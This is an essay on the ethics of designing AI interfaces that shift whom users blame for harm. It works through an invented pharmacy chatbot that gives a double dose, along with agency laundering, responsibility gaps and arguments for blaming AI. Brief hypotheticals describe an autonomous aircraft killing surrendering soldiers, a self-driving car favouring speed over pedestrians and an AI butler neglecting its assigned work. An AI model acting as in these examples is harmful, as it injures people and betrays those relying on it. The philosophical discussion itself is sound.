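# The ethics of designing AI to steer whom users blame

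## Whom people blame and which parts of a design can change it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, people may blame the system, the company that built it, the organisation that runs it, the person using it or the person it hurt. To blame someone is to judge that they did wrong and must answer for it, and often to resent them. Companies choose a system's name, apologies, warnings, explanations and arrangements for human supervision, and any of these can make one party look more at fault and another less. Blame-steering design means choosing such a feature in order to raise or lower the blame that users put on a particular party. The ethical question is whether designers may do this, and in whose favour. Answers draw on moral philosophy, law and the psychology of blame.

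### The pharmacy chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The pharmacy is the operator, the organisation that puts the system in front of users. A different company, the developer, built the language model that writes the answers. A customer who has missed a tablet of her heart medicine asks what to take now, and the chatbot's answer is twice the correct dose. She takes it and spends two nights in hospital. The leaflet in the box had the right instruction. The developer had warned the pharmacy that the model sometimes gets numbers wrong, and the pharmacy put it online without testing it on doses.

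The case is invented, but it is close to real ones. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, that found errors including a dangerously high drug dose.

The next four versions of the case keep the facts the same and change only the screen. In the persona version, the chatbot has a drawn face and the name Rosie, and it replies to the customer's complaint with "I'm so sorry, I made a mistake and I feel terrible." In the company version, the chatbot has no name and doesn't say "I". The page carries the pharmacy's logo, and the reply reads "Our pharmacy gave you a wrong dose", with a telephone number. In the notice version, a line under the text box warns customers that AI makes mistakes and that they must check every answer before they act on it. In the reasons version, the chatbot justifies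 the wrong dose by saying that a missed tablet lowers the level of the drug in the blood, so a double dose will restore it.

Four customers who each saw a different screen could easily give four different answers about who was at fault, even though the same companies did the same things each time.

### Responsibility and liability

People use the word "responsible" to make several different claims. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in 1968 with a story about a ship's captain, which Johnson reproduces in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with all aboard. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. He was also responsible for the loss in the sense that his conduct caused it. This is causal responsibility,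 which things can have as well as people; the captain himself always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he could understand and control what he did. Hart called this capacity responsibility.

The story ends with the captain alive and morally responsible for the deaths. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham explain moral responsibility as the combination of the other three kinds of responsibility. The captain had a duty, his conduct was a key part of why the ship sank, and he had both the mental capacity and the information to do better. Others may therefore rightly demand that he account for what he did. Following the philosopher Marina Oshana, Rubel and colleagues add that nobody becomes morally responsible just because others regard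 them as responsible. People can therefore blame the wrong party, and a design that changes whom they blame does not by itself change who is morally responsible.

Liability, a legal duty to pay or suffer a penalty for a harm, is also distinct from moral responsibility. In Hart's story, the courts found the captain liable for his negligence, so the two coincided, but in the version that Rubel and colleagues tell, the captain's employer has to pay for the lost lives and property. Johnson notes that under strict liability, a company may owe damages for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

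In the wrong-dose case, the chatbot had a task, and its output was certainly a cause of the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) accepts that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but holds that it has no moral duties or moral responsibility, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. The pharmacy looks much more like the captain, because it had a duty to give safe advice, helped to cause the harm, and knew about the chatbot's weakness with numbers. The developer also helped to cause the harm, but how far its duty reached once it had warned the pharmacy is open to argument. The customer took the tablets with the leaflet within reach, so she may bear a small share of the responsibility.

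The law might assign the costs differently, and might even assign them to an employee. In October 2026, a representative of the Pharmacists' Defence Association warned that pharmacists could become "liability sinks" for AI (Bone, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists' Defence Association*, 2026). A liability sink is a person who bears the legal costs of a system's failure, often because they are the easiest to sue.

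### The Path Model of Blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) explains whom people blame with a psychological model called the Path Model of Blame. It describes what people want to know before they blame someone and the order in which they usually want to know it.

1. Harm. The observer notices an event that breaks a norm. A customer is in hospital because of a wrong dose.
2. Cause. The observer looks for an agent, a person or a group, that caused the event. If there is none, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. The agent must also be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people do not blame infants.
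3. Intention. The observer judges whether the agent brought the event about on purpose. From here the path splits.
4. Reasons, if the agent acted on purpose. A good reason reduces blame, and a selfish or vengeful one increases it.
5. Duty and ability to prevent, if the agent did not act on purpose. The observer considers whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have. Ability includes being able to foresee the event as well as being able to stop it.

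In the pharmacy case, nobody meant to poison the customer, so a careful observer reaches step 5 and considers who should have caught the error and who could have.

Malle and colleagues hold that blame needs a warrant. People can be angry without knowing why, but someone who blames must be able to give grounds. After a failure, the screen is often the only place where a customer can find out who acted, who knew what and who was supposed to check, so whoever writes the screen supplies most of those grounds and can influence whom the customer blames. Customers may also demand less evidence in this setting, since *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later summary of the same model, lists online interaction among the conditions under which people's standards of evidence for blame decline.

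The model is better at ranking parties than at predicting how much blame each will get. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on harms from generative AI, with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. The jurors said which parties had caused the harm and which had a duty and an ability to prevent it, then divided the fault in percentages. With the AI system removed from the list of candidates, the party that the model ranked higher received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But when the model ranked two parties equally, jurors gave them shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Malle and colleagues had themselves listed the model's lack of quantitative predictions as a major limitation.

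### Which step each screen acts on

Someone who wants less blame can dispute any step on the path to it: "it never happened," "it wasn't me," "I didn't mean to," "I had to," or "I couldn't have known." An interface can reduce blame at the same steps without denying anything.

The persona version affects the search for a cause. An observer at step 2 needs an agent, and a name, a face and the word "I" present the chatbot, rather than the pharmacy, as that agent. "I made a mistake" is even true in a limited sense, since the chatbot did produce the error. Malle and colleagues, by contrast, place apology and remorse after the path, among the things that repair a relationship once blame exists, so an apology can reduce the customer's resentment without changing her view of who caused the harm. It is uncertain how far customers would accept Rosie as the culprit. Many participants in *Who's Sorry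 Now (2025)*, a study of chatbot apologies, separated "the system" into the code and the programmers and other people behind it.

The company version acts on the same step and points the customer to the pharmacy. It also bears on duty, because everyone knows that pharmacies are supposed to get doses right. *Blaming Humans and Machines (2023)* gives some support for expecting this to take blame off the machine. Participants who mentioned the developer or the user when explaining their judgment of an AI system blamed the system less. But they mentioned these parties unprompted, so the finding is a correlation and does not show what effect a logo would have. The company version also leaves out the developer, which a customer has no other way of discovering.

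The notice version affects step 5, as applied to the customer. The line under the text box gives her a duty to check and makes the error something she could have foreseen. Whether she could have prevented the harm depends on facts outside the screen. Here she could have checked the leaflet in the box. A customer asking late at night about two medicines whose leaflets do not mention each other would have the same duty but no way to carry it out. Porter and colleagues consider a responsibility badly assigned if the person cannot fulfil it in practice. It also matters how visible the notice is. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability (2025)*, an analysis of AI interfaces, found that disclaimers were in smaller, fainter and more peripheral text than statements of what the system can do. A notice like that may do more to assign blame afterwards than to prevent the error.

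The reasons version is unusual because it may increase the blame on both the chatbot and the customer. People look for reasons behind deliberate acts, so an explanation encourages the customer to treat the dose as the chatbot's decision and to judge it as one. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms (2022)* similarly argues that people may find algorithms blameworthy if they appear to give reasons for what they do. But the explanation also affects step 5. A customer who reads that a double dose will "restore the level" can doubt that claim or read it out to a pharmacist, so she is more able to prevent the harm and perhaps bears more of the blame for it.

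### Information, control and appearance

A designer can change blame in three ways, and they differ morally even when they move it by the same amount.

One way to change whom people blame is to give them true information they lacked. If the pharmacy adds to its reply that it never tested the model on doses, customers will probably blame the pharmacy more, with good reason.

Another option is to change who really has control. The pharmacy could send every question about doses to a pharmacist who has the customer's records open and enough time to read them. That pharmacist would deserve some blame for a wrong answer, because they could have stopped it. People's judgments respond to control of this kind. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had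 ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the system's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the system had picked the method, the user's rating fell to 50 and the system's rose to 74.

The remaining way to change whom people blame is to change only the design's appearance. The customer can't learn from Rosie's face who tested what, and the face doesn't make anyone better able to catch an error.

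The same feature can fit more than one description. An instruction to check every answer is useful to a customer with the leaflet in her hand, but it creates a false appearance of control for a customer who cannot check. So neither the screen alone nor a survey showing that blame has moved is enough to tell which kind of change a company has made.

Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, point out that designers add some human-like cues deliberately, such as a name or a voice, while others are by-products of training a model on text that people wrote. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish human-like design, which the designer creates, from anthropomorphism, which is the user's perception of the system as human-like. Even a deliberate cue can affect blame in ways nobody planned. The pharmacy may have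 chosen Rosie because shoppers found it friendly, and Rosie may also draw resentment away from the pharmacy as a side effect. It becomes blame-steering design once the pharmacy chooses or keeps Rosie for that purpose.

In an intermediate case, the pharmacy compares two versions, sees that customers who talked to Rosie complain less about the company, and keeps Rosie because it sells more vitamins. The lower blame is still a side effect, but the pharmacy now knows about it and could prevent it. By the reasoning in step 5, that is enough to make the pharmacy answerable for it.

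### An early study of blaming computers

People were blaming machines well before chatbots like Rosie. For *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computing students at a Californian university. They told the students about one computer system that gave a cancer patient too much radiation and another that rejected a qualified job applicant. Of the students, 83% attributed at least one aspect of agency to computers; 79% said that computers can make decisions and 45% that they can have intentions. On average, 21% consistently held the computer morally responsible for the error.

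When the students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications cited its part in the chain of events that led to the harm, whereas when they blamed people, 80% cited a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. In terms of the Path Model, the students mostly stopped at cause when they blamed the computer and went on to duty only when they blamed people.

Friedman and Millett also varied who was overseeing the system (nobody, a hospital orderly with little expertise, or the attending physician) and found no significant difference in how many students blamed the computer. But six or fewer students blamed it, so the study could hardly have detected a difference. The participants were a small group of technically trained young men, and the study shows only that knowing how computers work does not stop everyone from blaming them. In a later experiment by Nguyen and colleagues,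 with a larger and more varied group, 36% of mock jurors assigned at least some fault to the AI system, though the two tasks differ too much for the figures to show a trend.

Friedman and Millett argued that, because of this result, systems should be designed to make it clear to users that a human being is responsible for the consequences of using a computer.

### Four positions

That advice is an early form of one of four positions on how designers should use their influence over blame. It holds that design should keep blame on the companies and people behind a system and off the system, partly to prevent agency laundering. In agency laundering, someone hides their responsibility by letting a technology appear to have made the decision. A rival position is that designers should let the system accept blame for at least some harms, because there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm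 for which no person can fairly be held responsible. A third is that design should make users feel responsible, so that they stay alert and check what the system does. The fourth is that designers should not steer blame and should only give people an accurate picture of who did what and who could have prevented the harm.

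## The case for keeping blame on companies and people, not on the system

Friedman and Kahn (1992) argued in *Human agency and responsible computing* that only people can be morally responsible for what a computer does, and that a badly designed interface makes people forget this. Friedman and Millett repeated the argument three years later when they advised designers to show users that a human being is responsible.

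Friedman and Kahn begin their argument with two versions of a hiker's death. In one, the ground shifts and a boulder rolls onto the hiker. In the other, someone who wants the hiker dead pushes it. Only in the second is anyone to blame, because the person who pushed the boulder had beliefs and desires and chose to act on them. Friedman and Kahn hold that nothing can be morally responsible without such mental states, and that computers have none. For the claim about computers, they rely on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols according to a rule book. The answers are good, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers, and Searle thinks the same is true of a computer. Critics have disputed Searle's argument since 1980, and Friedman and Kahn limited their own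 conclusion to computers as people could conceive of them in 1992.

### How an interface can hide the people behind it

Friedman and Kahn describe two ways a system can distort people's sense of who is acting. A human-like manner can suggest that the computer has wishes and intentions. A system can also give users such a mechanical role that they no longer feel responsible for the result.

One piece of evidence about human-like systems comes from a simulated failure at a nuclear power plant, where operators could consult an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Although they had learned about its limits beforehand, they expected it to know about faults in the cooling system that nobody had reported to it. This evidence concerns trust and bears only indirectly on blame.

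Both distortions appear in Friedman and Kahn's discussion of APACHE, a computer model that determines when to withdraw life support from intensive care patients. If APACHE switched off the equipment itself, the family would see a machine making the decision, and the doctors could feel that they had not ended a life. Friedman and Kahn doubted that letting APACHE advise and a doctor decide would be enough to fix this. If the advice proved good for long enough, staff would start to follow it almost automatically, and a doctor who disagreed would seem to be challenging the whole medical community. The computer would then be deciding in practice, even if the rules left the decision to the doctor. Hospitals were not yet using APACHE on patients, so this was a prediction, but it gives a reason to doubt that wording alone can keep people responsible.

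### The computer as scapegoat

Friedman and Kahn's argument depends on computers having no minds. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum reached much the same conclusion without that premise, first in *Computing and Accountability* (1994), reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007), and then in a longer essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

Nissenbaum considers people accountable when they step forward to answer for a harm, like a pupil who raises his hand when the teacher asks who shot the spitball. Accountability matters for safety as well as fairness, because people who must answer for a harm have the strongest motive to prevent it. She described four barriers to accountability in computing: so many people work on a system that it is hard to tell who caused a failure; programmers treat bugs as natural hazards; people blame the computer; and software companies claim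 ownership of their products but refuse liability for them.

Nissenbaum's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died, between 1985 and 1987. The causes included coding errors, a faulty switch, poor testing and the lack of hardware safeguards that earlier models had. No single person had both made the important decisions and directly caused the injuries. Even the investigators who traced these faults called the overdoses accidents and said they did not wish to criticise the manufacturer. Nissenbaum objected that this confuses a case where it is hard to see who is to blame with one where nobody is.

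People blame the computer partly because it is usually the nearest cause of the harm, although nobody excuses a murderer because the bullet did the killing. Nissenbaum thought that the public sees computers differently from bullets because computers do jobs that responsible people used to do. A bank holds a loan adviser to account for approving a bad loan, but when a program replaces the adviser, the blame seems to pass to the program. Some people blame a computer to protect themselves, and others because they can't tell who else to blame. Either way, once they have one explanation, they tend to stop looking for the people involved. Nissenbaum therefore wanted institutions to work out which humans will answer for a job whenever a computer takes it over, without waiting for philosophers to settle whether computers really decide anything.

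*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Nissenbaum, applies her four barriers to machine learning. In one hypothetical example, a system detects tumours with 94% accuracy, and its engineers can excuse every missed tumour by pointing out that the system is performing as they promised. This treats the error rate as a fact about the machine, although people chose to accept it. The pharmacy could use the developer's warning in the same way. "The model sometimes gets numbers wrong" is true, but it leaves out that the pharmacy knew this and let the model answer questions about doses anyway.

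### Robots as tools

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2010) goes further and argues that nobody should describe robots as persons or give them moral or legal responsibility. By "slaves" she means things that people fully own. Philosophers have criticised the comparison with slavery, but her argument doesn't depend on it. People determine a robot's goals and behaviour, directly or by choosing how it learns, so treating the robot as responsible hides what its makers and owners owe to others. In a post for Princeton CITP, *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, she gives the phrase "killer robots" as an example, because it protects the people and organisations that use robots to kill.

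Bryson also answers those who expect future machines to deserve blame. She argues in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that people choose AI's place in society, since they construct both the machines and the ethical systems that apply to them. She thinks people should not build machines to which they would have moral obligations.

Bryson helped turn the tool view into rules for designers. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published five principles they had drafted in 2010. Three bear directly on blame: humans, not robots, are responsible agents; a robot's machine nature should be transparent; and it should be clear who is legally responsible for a robot.

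The last of these is essential, because calling something a tool usually directs attention to whoever is using it. If someone breaks a window with a hammer, few people blame the hammer's maker. A pharmacy that called its chatbot "just a tool" could make the customer look like a careless user. Cooper and colleagues warn that a company can scapegoat the user by alleging misuse when its own interface was unclear or misleading. So the tool view protects the customer only if the screen also shows which companies are behind the tool.

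### Agency laundering

A company can launder its agency without claiming that its machine is a person. Rubel and colleagues named agency laundering after money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with an honest business's income to hide where the cash came from.

Their example has no computer in it. The head of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies, the study of a long-abandoned theory of fire, but does not want to anger the colleagues who teach it. She has the authority to abolish it herself. Instead she appoints a committee of people who she knows want to get rid of it, and when the teachers complain, she tells them that it was the committee's decision. An agent launders its agency when it meets five conditions:

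1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity. The head is responsible for what the department teaches.
2. The agent ensures that some other person, process or thing helps to cause what happens in that area. The head hands the decision to the committee.
3. The agent openly or implicitly credits the other party's actions with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. The head lets people believe that the committee will weigh the evidence fairly.
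4. By doing these things, the agent obscures how far it caused the outcome itself. The committee appears to have made a decision that the head had arranged.
5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible. The teachers never hear the head's real reasons, and do not know that they should ask for them.

The fifth condition matters most, because moral responsibility means owing others an account. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, show this with a second department head, who also wants to abolish phlogiston studies and expects the committee to agree, but appoints it because they sincerely believe that departments should govern themselves democratically. This head has to explain only the decision to delegate, which everyone can see, so delegation is not in itself laundering.

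Facebook's advertising system is their main corporate case. In 2017, reporters from ProPublica found that advertisers could target a category of users called "Jew hater". The category was too small for an effective advertisement, so the system suggested adding others, and Facebook approved the reporters' advertisement with minor changes. The company said algorithms had generated the categories from what users had entered in their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said Facebook "never intended or anticipated" such a use.

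Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true, but think it answered the wrong question. Facebook was responsible for its advertising platform (condition 1) and let algorithms create and suggest the categories (2). By selling advertisements on that basis with little human oversight, it implied that the categories were relevant and appropriate (3). The algorithms' role then drew attention away from Facebook's own (4). Facebook owed an explanation of why it had built a system that saved on human labour and left racists free to find an audience, but it gave none (5). People who think Facebook had no duty to police its advertising categories will be less troubled by the case. But Rubel and colleagues hold that a company can launder its agency even when it has met its other duties, because the wrong lies in preventing people from demanding an account.

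### When Rosie meets the five conditions

In the pharmacy case, the first two conditions hold whatever the screen shows. The pharmacy has a duty to give safe advice about doses, and it used the chatbot to help provide that advice.

The third also holds, because a pharmacy that lets a chatbot answer questions about medicines implies that the answers are reliable enough to follow. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes weakens this implication but doesn't remove it. The words "I feel terrible" in Rosie's apology also suggest that the chatbot has a conscience and can answer for what it did.

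The fourth condition holds because "I made a mistake" refers only to the wrong dose and leaves out the pharmacy's earlier decision to put the chatbot online without testing it on doses. If the customer gets only the apology, nobody has explained that decision and she has no way of knowing about it. The fifth condition then holds too, which means the pharmacy has laundered its agency.

Rosie could keep her name and face but reply, "The dose in this chat was wrong. Our pharmacy runs this service and did not test it on doses. Our head of safety will call you today to explain why." If the call takes place and the explanation is honest, the fourth and fifth conditions are not met, so there is no agency laundering. A chatbot with no name or face could reply "A system error has occurred" without further information, which would hide the pharmacy just as effectively as Rosie's apology does. A persona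 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agency laundering, although an apologetic one makes it easier.

None of the pharmacy's staff chose to recommend a double dose, but the pharmacy, like the democratic department head, still has to explain why it delegated questions about doses to a chatbot and what it checked first. The pharmacy also can't excuse itself by saying that language models are too opaque for anyone to foresee their errors. Rubel and colleagues discuss a toymaker that sells a self-learning robot without fully testing whether it might knock over a small child. If the toymaker responds to an injury by claiming that nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn, its appeal to a responsibility gap is itself a way of laundering agency. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist.

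If the pharmacy chose Rosie only because shoppers liked her, any laundering would be accidental. Rubel and colleagues think their definition allows for this, but they do not settle how wrong it would be.

### What the design would look like

The philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr extends the argument to the everyday vocabulary of AI. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr objects to words such as "learning", "hallucinating" and "companion" because they ascribe human qualities to what are, as far as anyone knows, inanimate things. Factory machines lift far more than any person can, Wasserziehr points out, yet people don't traditionally call them strong. Wasserziehr worries that people who treat AI as a moral agent forget that it is a tool built by people with their own, often commercial, interests.

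Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, a May 2026 commentary, recommends that lawmakers use operational verbs, which describe what a system does in testable terms, such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank". It says "decide" should be kept for the person or institution whose act has legal or practical effects. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could specify that a particular contractor uses a face-matching algorithm that a particular developer trained on specified data, with defined match thresholds.

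Precise words can also help show who was at fault. Brookings notes that people use "hallucination" for several different problems, including missing source material, unclear prompts and tampering with the training data. The user may be responsible for an unclear prompt, and the operator for missing source material. Someone who hears only that the AI hallucinated can't tell which problem occurred.

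Most of these proposals concern the wording of laws, so they would have to be extended to cover a chatbot's replies. But Brookings asks policymakers to consider whether human-like design is necessary for each use, and suggests reducing it in higher-risk areas such as mental health and employment. Advice about heart medicine seems to be another higher-risk area.

The pharmacy's reply after the error might read: "The program on this page generated a wrong dose. Our pharmacy runs the program and did not test it on doses. Another company built the language model and had warned us that it can get numbers wrong. We are sorry, and we will explain what happened." The real reply would name both companies and give a way to reach them. The apology comes from the pharmacy, which can pay compensation and change its procedures, while the program expresses no guilt.

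Naming the companies matters more than removing the human-like words. "Your dose was miscalculated" has no human-like words, but it doesn't tell the customer who did what. Few companies would volunteer the sentence about testing, since it could be used against them in court. This may be why supporters of the view don't rely on designers' goodwill alone. Brookings addresses lawmakers, and Nissenbaum wanted companies to be strictly liable for defective consumer software.

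### Objections and replies

Plain wording such as "the program generated an output" can also mislead people, by making an AI agent sound like a calculator. An agent carries out a task over many steps and may choose a method that nobody at the developer or the operator selected or foresaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who calls technologies "active mediators" that help shape what people perceive and do. This seems a better description of an AI agent than "tool". Bryson's claim that humans fully author a machine's goals is also hard to accept for agents, because a developer can choose how a model learns without knowing everything the model will do.

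But someone has to give an agent the freedom to act, and a plainly worded message can include that fact too. Suppose the pharmacy's system reorders medicines by itself and orders the wrong one. A customer who reads "The program placed this order without a pharmacist's approval, because we set it up to do so" learns more about the system's independence than one who reads "I placed this order", and she also learns who allowed it. The objection is therefore stronger against vague operational wording, and against the word "tool", than against naming the company.

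Another objection is that people will see minds in machines whatever designers do. Friedman and Kahn cite children who accused Merlin, an electronic game that played noughts and crosses, of cheating. Merlin had no face or life story, so removing Rosie's name may achieve nothing. Brookings agrees that the tendency is strong but reports that realistic voices, named personas and emotional language increase it, so designers can at least avoid making it worse. Only experiments can show whether a less human-like system also attracts less blame. But a customer who believes that Rosie has a mind can still learn from the screen which company put Rosie there.

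Human-like speech is also useful. Brookings accepts that it can make systems feel more helpful, and Wasserziehr mentions the millions of people who rely on AI companions. A customer who finds forms confusing may describe her symptoms much better in a friendly conversation. The view can allow for this, since Friedman and Kahn objected only to impersonation and not to computers that talk. The pharmacy could let Rosie chat about opening hours and deliveries but answer all complaints and questions about doses in its own name. That compromise would be much harder for a companion app, because its customers are paying for the apparent feelings.

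The hardest objection to answer is that a design that points to the company can blame it unfairly. If the pharmacy had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the customer had typed in the wrong tablet strength, "Our pharmacy gave you a wrong dose" would be as misleading as Rosie's apology. Nissenbaum accepted that some failures are nobody's fault, but she wanted people to assume that someone is accountable until a careful investigation shows otherwise. Under the theory of agency laundering, the pharmacy must also give an account, and an honest one might clear it. These arguments therefore support a screen that names the company as the party that must explain what happened, but not one that declares it guilty in advance.

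The screen also should not name only one party. Nissenbaum held that several people can each be fully accountable for the same harm, so finding one does not excuse the rest. Showing only the pharmacy's logo is not enough, because Cooper and colleagues argue that the maker of a general-purpose model may share the blame if it did not make the intended uses clear. Naming an individual employee carries a greater risk. Rubel and colleagues point out that a company can use a person as easily as a machine to obscure its own responsibility. Naming the pharmacist on duty would follow Friedman and Millett's advice to show a responsible human, but it could still protect the managers who decided not to test the chatbot.

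## The case for letting the system accept blame

Keeping blame on companies and people makes sense only if one of them deserves it. In a responsibility gap nobody does, so blaming the pharmacy on screen would be unjust, while blaming no one would leave an injured customer with nobody to confront. One way to avoid both problems is to let the system itself take the blame, although the philosophers who first described the gap did not propose this.

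### How a harm could be nobody's fault

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the condition, common to most theories of responsibility, that people are responsible for an event only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. People can meet this condition with ordinary machines because the manufacturer knows how the machine behaves and describes it in a manual. An operator who ignores the manual is responsible for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as described.

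Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this arrangement in stages. A programmer who writes explicit rules can find the faulty one and correct it. In a neural network, no single readable rule produces an answer, so the programmer can only train and test it. If the system also keeps learning after the sale, its behaviour starts to depend on events the manufacturer never saw, and making errors is part of how it learns. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do, so Matthias thought it unjust to blame either. In his view, society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

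Much depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. In the pharmacy case, nobody could have predicted that the chatbot would double this customer's dose. But after the developer's warning, the pharmacy could predict that some customers would get wrong doses, and that is enough to blame it for skipping the tests. A version of the case where the chatbot was tested is a better candidate for a responsibility gap. Suppose the developer and the pharmacy spent a year testing it on dosing questions, with pharmacists checking every answer, and found no errors. The first wrong dose comes from an odd turn of phrase that no tester had thought of.

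Robert Sparrow arrived at a gap by elimination in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous military aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft is working as built, and has perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow looked for someone to hold responsible for this war crime and found a trilemma:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. They also built it to make choices that they had not made for it.
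- The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target.
- The aircraft did choose the target, but Sparrow held that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

Sparrow also held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. That premise is hard to apply to a pharmacy, because people accept that some hospital deaths are nobody's fault and don't close hospitals over them. But Sparrow's point about the programmers fits the developer of the pharmacy's system well, since the developer gave a warning and its customer went ahead anyway.

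In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people who see an agent cause serious harm look for someone to punish. As robots cause more of the harm, people will increasingly want to punish robots and the companies involved. But a robot can't deserve punishment, and the company often won't either, so there will be no proper target. Danaher feared that people would settle for scapegoats and lose respect for the law. He also saw an opportunity for those who want to abandon retribution.

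### Attempts to close the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that a gap appears only if responsibility is a single thing with one fixed set of conditions. In practice, people hold each other responsible in several ways. They ask for reasons, judge someone's character and impose sanctions, and some of these still make sense when a machine is involved. In the tested version, the customer can't fairly resent the pharmacy for carelessness, but she can still demand to know why it gave this job to a chatbot and what it will change.

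A more familiar reply traces blame back to earlier choices. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to control his ship by the time he lost it, but he chose to drink. Similarly, a company that can't control a model's answers still chose to release it. As Manuel Vargas pointed out in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the harm when they made the earlier choice. His example is a manager who is cruel to the employees he lays off, and who became that sort of person because at fifteen he thought it would impress girls. He could hardly have foreseen the layoffs at that age. Tracing leads to a careless decision in the untested version of the pharmacy case and to a careful one in the tested version.

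In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed filling the gap by having a person of high standing agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even with no other causal link to the harm. A chief pharmacist could sign a similar agreement, and their name could appear on the screen. If nobody suitable will sign, that is a good reason not to use the system.

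An undertaking like this gives the customer someone who has to answer her. It doesn't make the chief pharmacist careless, so the customer would have no more reason to resent them than before. It has to be voluntary, because a pharmacist who signs to keep their job looks a lot like the liability sink that the Pharmacists' Defence Association warned about.

Together, these replies leave few real gaps. Somebody can nearly always give an explanation, and somebody has often made a bad decision earlier. The remaining gaps are the tested version and similar cases, where everyone took reasonable care and the customer is still in hospital and angry.

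### A reason to blame machines

Whether a system can deserve blame is a separate matter from whether blaming it does any good. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, concentrate on the second. They limit their argument to systems that are agents in a minimal sense, with states that represent how things are, states that act as goals, and the ability to act on both. Toddlers and many animals are agents in this sense, and Altehenger and Menges assume that many AI systems are too. They then rely on two premises:

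1. Blaming has several valuable functions, meaning good effects.
2. If blaming would still serve enough of those functions when people directed it at a new kind of thing, people have some reason to direct it at that kind of thing.

Philosophers call this a pro tanto reason. It counts for something, but stronger reasons can outweigh it.

Most of the paper is about which functions blame can still serve when it is directed at an AI system. Altehenger and Menges set aside retribution, because they don't think it good in itself that guilty people suffer, and because blame is unlikely to hurt a system that has no experiences. They are more hopeful about changing behaviour. A system could pass complaints to a human who adjusts it, or learn from them directly. Once it had learned, it wouldn't relapse through weakness of will, and a well-programmed system wouldn't respond to blame by blaming somebody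 else.

Blame also starts conversations. Someone who blames a friend for a cruel joke gives her a chance to explain herself or ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges doubted that the AI systems of the time could take part in such a conversation, since even their designers could not explain particular decisions the systems made. But people still learn from discussing the wrongs of slaveholders and Nazis who are long dead. A self-driving car that prioritizes speed over pedestrians' safety could prompt the same kind of discussion.

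Two further functions of blame don't require the car to understand anything. A pedestrian who blames it is protesting that her safety matters, and a bystander who joins in signals that he is on her side. Finally, blame helps people manage relationships. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that replaces a butler and starts to neglect the staff plan to search for bargains online. Its users stop relying on it, much as donors might give less to a charity that has misused their money.

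This last case is the least convincing example of blame. People also stop relying on a leaking kettle without thinking it has wronged them. Altehenger and Menges could reply that the staff-planning system, unlike a kettle, has priorities that can fall short of what its users may expect. But users can respond to that without resenting the system or demanding an answer from it.

The second premise also has the odd consequence that a crowd would have some reason to publicly scold an innocent shop assistant, because the scolding would still signal the crowd's values. The scolding is wrong because it is unfair to the assistant. Altehenger and Menges think this kind of unfairness disappears when the target is an AI system, because blame doesn't harm it. Their argument therefore depends on systems that blame can't hurt. If a future system could suffer from blame, people would have to show that it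 deserved the blame first.

### Can blame have a target that doesn't understand it?

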